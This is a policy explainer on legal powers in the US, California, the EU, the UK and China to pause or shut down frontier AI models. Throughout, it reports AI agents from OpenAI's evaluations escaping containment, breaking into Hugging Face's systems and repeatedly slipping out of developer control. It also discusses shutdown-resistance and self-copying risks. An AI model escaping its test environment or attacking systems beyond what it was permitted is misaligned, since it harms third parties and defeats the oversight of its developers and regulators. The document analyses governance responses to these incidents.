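Only the **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** would stop advanced training nationwide. Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) introduced the Senate version on September 23, and Rep. Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced the House version a day later. The bill's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so the bill would cover models well below today's frontier. The head of the department created by the bill could adjust the threshold every year.

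During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and developers could not deploy unreleased ones, The Standard reports. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Its length is hard to predict because it could grow without a vote to extend it if Congress underfunded the department or the president was slow to fill its posts.

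The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a much lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests, and developers and officials would probably argue about whether some existing models already meet it.

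### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The AI Kill Switch Act's sponsors introduced it just after the breach, but Broadband Breakfast questioned whether it would have applied to that incident. The bill's wording supports that doubt.

OpenAI attributed the breach to a combination of its released model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Both probably used more than $100 million worth of computing. The unreleased model still falls outside the bill because OpenAI was not offering it to anyone and had earned nothing from it.

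Read literally, the bill would not yet cover GPT-5.6 Sol, because the revenue test looks at the previous calendar year and the model did not exist in 2025. The same reading would exempt every new model until at least the January after its release. A court might avoid this result by treating OpenAI's whole family of models as one "technology", since the bill defines an AI system broadly. DHS could also fix the problem when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, which the bill would require within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

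Even if DHS had done so, the incident would still have to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation. The company would argue that the exclusion applies. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the agents left any controlled environment when they reached the open internet. That is a good reply about red-teaming, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the evaluation was still a structured test even though the agents got out.

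DHS would also have to classify the breach as one of the four kinds of incident. The most likely is the pursuit of an unintended goal, because OpenAI had asked its models to exploit computer systems, but presumably not Hugging Face's.

The act as written probably would not have applied. It would have had a reasonable chance of applying if DHS had first rewritten the definitions and a court had then read the testing exclusion narrowly. Even then, it would not have stopped the intrusion, which Hugging Face ended before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. DHS could only have ordered OpenAI to stop running the models after the intrusion had ended. If the 15-day reporting period had started when OpenAI announced its role on July 21, the company could have waited until August 5 to report.

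The FRONTIER Act deals with this case better. It treats "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for tests, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI would very likely have had to report the breach. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the Commerce Secretary would have had to show a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

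### The free-speech objection

All of these bills would give officials more power over companies that produce text, images and software. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits, which puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. An official who can take a model offline at will could use that power, or threaten to, against a company whose model gives answers the administration dislikes.

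In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules unconstitutionally restrained speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. A developer could make a similar argument about publishing weights or about a model's answers. That argument would be harder to make about a training run, because the computation doesn't communicate anything to anyone.

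Supporters of legislation can reply that a statute would bind the government too. The FRONTIER Act would give developers protections that Anthropic did not have in June. The Commerce Secretary would have to give written reasons, publish final orders, state the conditions for lifting them and defend them in court. The Act's emergency procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction imposed on that ground by another route.

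This is a fairly good answer to Londono, but it has two weaknesses. Courts could not review a provisional order while it was in force, except on constitutional grounds, so a company might be shut down for weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Whether the exclusivity clause applies depends on officials' reasons for acting. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence in his letter to Anthropic, and a future Secretary could give the same reason and use export controls as before. The AI Kill Switch Act has no exclusivity clause, so officials would gain a new power in addition to all their existing ones.

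## Can US states order a shutdown?

California could reach more frontier developers than any other state, but its officials have no power to order a developer to shut down a model. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are based a short drive south. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom counted 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as Californian. State law therefore binds many of the people who decide whether a training run continues, even when the chips are in Texas.

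The state also has a lot to lose from a shutdown. It attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, California nearly enacted SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the finished model and its derivatives. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the shutdown duty applied only to models the developers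 controlled.

SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models, but it didn't give any official the power to order a shutdown. The attorney general would have had to seek one in court.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, but that it had to be based on evidence and science. *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Mehta Stein and Harris, 2025) compared the working group Newsom then proposed to the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. The group's June 2025 report showed more urgency than that comparison suggests, warning that the chance to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely" (quoted in TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*).

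Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

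If a developer's published framework commits it to pausing at some level of danger and it doesn't pause, California's attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53. But the developer can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The law also limits reportable incidents to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Nobody died or was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report the break-in under SB 53.

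In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, on who checks developers' claims. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess models for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law gives verification organisations a way to impose their recommendations.

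On September 18 Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend further changes by November 16. He asked how the state could require a kill switch, place external evaluators inside AI companies and make developers report incidents like the recent hackings. The bill he vetoed two years earlier included some of these measures.

### The proposed emergency power

The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom announced it on November 18 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to pass a bill before any official could use the powers the report recommends.

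Press accounts of the report, chiefly UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* and Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, describe an emergency power that would work roughly like this:

1. The developer acts first. It would need a containment protocol, prepared with its cloud providers, for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access to its models.
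2. If the developer can't or won't contain the problem, state officials could order it to halt the model. They would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control.
3. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. Cutting an agent's internet access might be enough in some cases.
4. The order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it. The developer could ask the court for a temporary injunction against it.
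5. Officials would lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.
6. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

California's procedure would be a considerable improvement on the one Commerce used against Anthropic in June, because the developer would know what officials had to prove and when the order should end. It would also be broader in one respect than the federal AI Kill Switch Act, which allows a shutdown order only after an incident. California could act on a serious risk, so an evaluator's warning might be enough. The containment protocols would include stopping training, so the state could probably also halt work on an unreleased model.

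A lot depends on what "compelling evidence" means, because it isn't a standard level of proof in American courts. Legislators would need to define it or leave judges to do so during an emergency. Evidence that a model might escape control is likely to consist of test results that the developer's engineers understand better than anyone in the state government.

The agency proposes addressing that problem with better auditors. Licensed verification organisations would assess models throughout development and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise, and the agency suggests considering whether officials should assign auditors to companies, which currently choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure"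 to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reported.

Independent bodies would also regularly test the containment protocols to check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. An untested protocol might fail the first time someone needs it.

The agency also wants developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, or within 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 already has a 24-hour deadline for imminent threats, so that change is smaller than it sounds. Widening the definition of an incident may matter more than either deadline. But no deadline helps much until the developer notices the incident, as in the Hugging Face breach.

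#### Limits on recursive self-improvement

The agency also proposes giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and officials could restrict that work if it carried a catastrophic risk.

This is the only part of the report that might slow frontier development generally, because officials could set a cap before any particular model had gone wrong. The cap would be hard to write because programmers at AI companies already use models to write code, and the state would have to decide how much of that counts as a model designing its successor. A cap based on reported computing would also require auditors who could check what the computing was for.

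A proposed California ballot initiative would go further by creating a commission to regulate frontier AI companies. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could delay an expansion of a model's capabilities in limited circumstances and issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm.

#### How soon could this become law?

Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer said the company was encouraged that the report advanced discussion of issues such as independent evaluation, but this falls short of endorsing the shutdown power.

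An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. The legislature could make it effective immediately by passing it as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Newsom has also raised the possibility of a special session, which could shorten the wait.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

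The version that New York's legislature first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The negotiated version dropped this ban, which would have given the attorney general a clear ground for asking a judge to block a release but would not have stopped a training run.

Illinois also has a frontier-safety law, SB 315. CalMatters describes it and New York's law as similar to SB 53. Laws of this type require developers to tell officials more about what they are doing, and penalise those who don't. The developer still decides whether to stop a model.

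### What could a court order OpenAI to do?

A state's attorney general can ask a judge for a stop order under general consumer and nuisance law, so the state doesn't necessarily need an AI law to get one. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents.

California Attorney General Bonta makes two claims against OpenAI in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, the legal category for conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them and missed signs that its agents had already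 escaped.

He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time he sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

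Bonta wants $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI entities for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the fines would total only $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted, for instance, each misleading statement to a customer as a violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

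An injunction could matter much more. The state's suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). For example, a judge might require training runs to stop automatically when an agent leaves its test environment. Bonta alleges that on September 20 OpenAI detected an escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

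The Unfair Competition Law lets judges make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair practice. A judge could therefore pause part of OpenAI's research by forbidding it from testing its most dangerous models until it could show that its containment worked. A judge seems unlikely to forbid training altogether, because Bonta objects to how OpenAI develops its models, not to its developing them at all.

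Lawsuits are also slow. A judge could issue a preliminary injunction before trial if Bonta asked for one and made a strong enough case, but this would still take much longer than Commerce's action in June, which took hours. The dispute over evidence could cause further delay. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Officials with an emergency shutdown power would face the same problem if a company withheld the evidence they needed to justify using it.

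Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Their suit could affect more of the industry than Bonta's, but it is legally weaker because the law requires private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to show that they lost money or property.

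Other attorneys general have mostly targeted chatbot output. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice. In January 2026 Bonta demanded that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, stop the creation of sexual deepfakes (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Such suits and letters can make a company change or withdraw a product, but they don't stop it from training another model.

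### Control over land and electricity

States and local governments have firmer legal control over data centres than over models. They decide what companies may build on a site, and state regulators oversee many of the utilities that supply it. Someone who wanted to slow AI development might start with building permits and the power supply.

A pause on grid approvals, like the one in Texas, delays data centres that are still waiting for a connection. A ballot measure against new data centres, like those voters considered in November, can stop a project even earlier. Both can limit how much computing power developers have in two or three years, and so the size of their future training runs. But neither stops a training run already under way, because its chips are already installed and its power is already connected. The developer may also find another state that wants the investment, or generate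 power on site.

Cutting power to an existing data centre is a different matter. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to be able to reduce their demand when the grid runs short. This at least shows that a state can require the equipment for a remote power cut, but the law is meant to prevent blackouts, and a dangerous AI model wouldn't trigger it. Colgan and colleagues point to backup generators, which would also limit the effect of such a cut.

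### Would a state shutdown order hold up?

If California enacted the emergency power and used it, the developer would almost certainly sue and would have at least two constitutional arguments besides free speech.

The first is **federal pre-emption**, the rule that federal law overrides state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict. Congress has not passed a general ban on state AI laws. In 2025 it considered including a moratorium on them in President Trump's spending package, Government Technology reported, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges.

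The FRONTIER Act's restriction on state laws could leave California with the authority to stop a model but without the audits and reports it would use to decide when to do so, because the restriction doesn't clearly cover a shutdown power.

A state shutdown order could conflict with federal authority even without a new federal law. If the Pentagon had claimed a developer's computing capacity under the Defense Production Act, a state order to switch that capacity off would probably fail. States also can't directly regulate the federal government's own operations, so California would find it very hard to stop a model that a federal agency was running.

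The second argument concerns **interstate commerce**. Courts can strike down a state law that burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state's own residents. California has a helpful precedent from 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

But the pork law applied to sales inside California, whereas shutting down a frontier model would cut off customers in every state. California could limit its order to service within the state. Florida's attorney general made a similarly limited request in a complaint against OpenAI, asking a court to end the company's alleged practices "in the State of Florida." Such an order would be easier to defend but nearly useless against a model that was out of control, since an agent running in Texas can attack a computer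 in California. A judge who believed the danger was real would probably accept a broader order. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure should also help the state.

A California court could restrict **models running outside the state** because its orders bind people and companies wherever their machines are. A judge could order OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, to stop a training run in Texas and hold the company in contempt if it refused. California would have a weaker claim over SpaceX, which moved its headquarters to Texas but still does business in California. It would have very little power over a Chinese developer with no staff or assets in the state.

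Copies that the developer doesn't control are harder to shut down. The Government Operations Agency acknowledges that models already deployed on independent outside servers are difficult to disable, according to Al Bayan. California could order a local cloud provider to remove such a copy, but it would need a foreign government's help to remove one from a server abroad.

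## What can the EU, the UK and China stop?

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can order a developer to take a frontier model off the EU market, under a law written with such models in mind. It gained this power on August 2, 2026, and had not used it by early December. No official in the United States or Britain has an equivalent power.

Binding requirements to stop AI systems are rare. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found such requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when the system could run again.

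The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission's powers over frontier models come from other parts of the Act, which started on time.

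### The Commission's powers, from notification to recall

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission can also classify other models as posing systemic risk because of their capabilities or their reach in the EU market.

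Developers plan their largest runs well ahead, so the Commission may receive notice of a model before its training ends. No US federal agency has a right to that information. But the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval and can keep training while officials review the notice.

Developers of these models also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, sets out the details. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They also promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. This commitment could in principle halt a training run, but each company decides what counts as acceptable.

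If officials suspect a problem, they can escalate in four steps:

1. **Request information (Article 91).** The Commission can ask for documents that show whether the developer is meeting its duties. It can fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.
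3. **Require measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Impose a fine (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

When it evaluates a model, the European Commission can make intrusive demands that CAISI can't. Under the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did.

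The regulation also contains an emergency power, which took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the closest EU equivalent to the June order against Anthropic.

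The Commission would first need a prima facie finding that the developer had broken the Act, so danger alone would not be enough. That finding may not be hard to make, since the duty to reduce systemic risk is broad and officials could argue that the developer of a model dangerous enough to ban must have breached it. A developer might respond in court that a power this strong belongs in the Act, not in a procedural regulation.

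A developer could comply with a recall by blocking European users, while still serving everyone else and training the model's successor. If it refused to withdraw the model, the Commission would mainly have to rely on a fine. A company with €30 billion in annual sales would risk at most €900 million for an infringement, which it might be willing to pay if it thought it was close to winning the AI race. A recall also wouldn't remove copies of published weights.

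European regulators have used privacy law to stop a running AI service. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. People elsewhere could still use it. In 2024 Ireland's regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to suspend it. This is probably the closest a European authority has come to stopping frontier training, but the developer could carry on with other data.

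### Does the AI Act apply before a model's release?

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that is still in training or that only its developer's staff can use. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer's loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

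Like Regnier, a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act after an escape but could not stop an ordinary training run just because the model looked dangerous.

The law can arguably be read more widely. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes that a developer's duties last throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Commission thinks begins with the large pre-training run. Article 55 also requires developers to assess the risks from both developing and selling a model. A developer that planned to release a model in Europe would therefore struggle to argue that its conduct during training was irrelevant.

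These duties are harder to apply to a model that never leaves the company. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo for the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) found four ways the Act might cover such models, and several objections based on the Act's exemptions. The Act's preamble excludes a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for its successor might well be essential to providing a product, but no court has ruled on this.

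Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume the Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house. She adds that this matters especially for recursive self-improvement, because the models that do AI research are often used only by their developer. If the Act doesn't cover those models, the Commission would have no authority over them until the developer released one or lost control of it.

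According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The Commission has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because OpenAI had released it.

The Commission might also argue that the test became a real-world test once the agents reached the open internet. That argument seems weak, because the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does to gather data about a system's intended purpose, and OpenAI presumably didn't intend to test its agents on Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think the Act doesn't apply to the incidents.

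A more promising argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly, as people familiar with the matter suggested to Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Timing could still be a problem, because the developers' duties had applied since August 2025 but the Commission's power to fine them began only after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't punish earlier conduct, and the Commission could reply that the poor risk assessment continued after the power took effect.

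### What the Commission has done since August 2

By early December, the Commission had sent many questions but had not announced any formal proceeding, compulsory evaluation, restriction or fine for any frontier developer.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on August 29 according to Mondaq. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, external evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The AI Office also launched a whistleblower tool, which could help it learn about models that a company has not released.

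When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents at the Commission's daily briefing on September 11, Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

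In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later confirmed that on November 6 she had sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe.

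According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen acknowledged that although the companies had reported incidents, her officials at the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, but said the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. More than four months after the Hugging Face breach, the EU was still collecting information about it, whereas Commerce took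 less than a day to act against Anthropic in June.

#### Staff, access and political will

The New Indian Express reports that the AI Office employs about 125 people. Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of its staff worked on AI safety. Forty is a substantial number for a government body, but those staff have to keep up with every frontier developer that sells in Europe. Benifei thinks the office has nowhere near enough staff.

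The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of up to 60 independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can formally alert the office to a risk, and a third of the members can ask the office to request information from a developer. The office may refuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents of loss of control and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

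A bigger problem is that the US government may be able to keep a model from the Commission. It took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export control order, and an EU official told The New Indian Express that this could happen again. The Commission can demand a model's weights, but a US licence requirement could make it illegal for the developer to hand them over. The Commission could then fine the company for refusing, but the fine would not give it access to the model.

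The same official admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on US technology. President Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. A recall would be much more provocative than a request for documents, so the Commission's threat is less credible than its legal authority suggests. Virkkunen seems to expect developers to hold back dangerous models themselves. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

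The Commission moves faster when the problem is harmful content. On December 2, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The same day, the Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta questions about such apps, though under a separate law on digital services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies that break the ban can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to control a frontier model.

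### The UK tests models by agreement

No UK body has a statutory power to stop a model's release because the model is too dangerous. The government does have one of the world's leading teams for finding out whether a model is dangerous, the AI Security Institute, which is part of its technology department. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its researchers test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how easily users can get around the models' safeguards.

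The institute can't demand access to models and sees only those that developers agree to share. If it found a serious danger, it could only warn the developer, ministers and the public. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, which is based in London, of breaking its public safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company had shared the model with the institute only after the release.

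British ministers and regulators do have some general powers that they might try to use:

- The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data. In October 2023 the commissioner threatened to do this over Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, but closed the case after Snap improved its risk assessment.
- Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to block a service that breaks the Online Safety Act, which mainly concerns illegal content and content that harms children.
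- Ministers can block foreign or domestic buyers from acquiring sensitive technology under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor to a Chinese company. They could perhaps stop a developer from selling its weights to a particular buyer, but this power doesn't fit an ordinary public release.
- Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities for up to 30 days.

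Only the emergency regulations could plausibly stop training. They would bind Google DeepMind's staff in London and any data centre in Britain, but would have little effect on a developer whose staff and hardware are in the United States. The government could make them only if an emergency were happening or about to happen, and a worrying test result might not qualify. Parliament would also have to approve the regulations within seven days. No government has ever used this part of the 2004 act.

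In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November that the government would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence. By September 2026 the government had still not introduced the bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a separate bill to create an AI regulator, but such bills rarely become law without the government's support. Kyle's plan would have guaranteed that the institute could test models, but the government would have needed a further power to block the release of one that did badly.

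### China reviews models before public release

Chinese officials decide which AI models companies can offer to the public, and they use this power routinely. But they mainly control the content a model produces, not how capable it is.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company has to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, launching a chatbot works roughly like this:

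1. The company checks its training data and its model's answers against a national standard.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which can test the model itself.
3. The central CAC reviews the application and, if it is satisfied, the service joins a public list of approved services. The list had 346 entries by the end of March 2025.

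Officials call this filing, but a company that hasn't completed it can't lawfully launch, so it is close to a licence.

The technical standard, first issued in 2024, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is violations of "core socialist values", which include calls to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, individual rights such as privacy, and accuracy in sensitive services. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked.

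None of these tests measures whether a model can hack a computer or escape a test environment. The 2024 version urged companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no limits on these abilities. A model can therefore pass or fail because of how it handles forbidden subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, regardless of how capable it is.

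The measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They contain no compute threshold, so a developer can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing. The standard bars companies from training on a data source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, but it doesn't limit how much computing power they can use.

Regulators can also suspend services that are already running. In 2024, officials in Chongqing suspended an AI writing site's text generator for 15 days over illegal content. In June 2025, the rival companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot all disabled their chatbots' photo-recognition features across China during the national university entrance exam, to prevent cheating. It isn't clear whether officials ordered this or the companies acted on what they knew officials wanted.

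#### Has Beijing used informal pressure to slow training?

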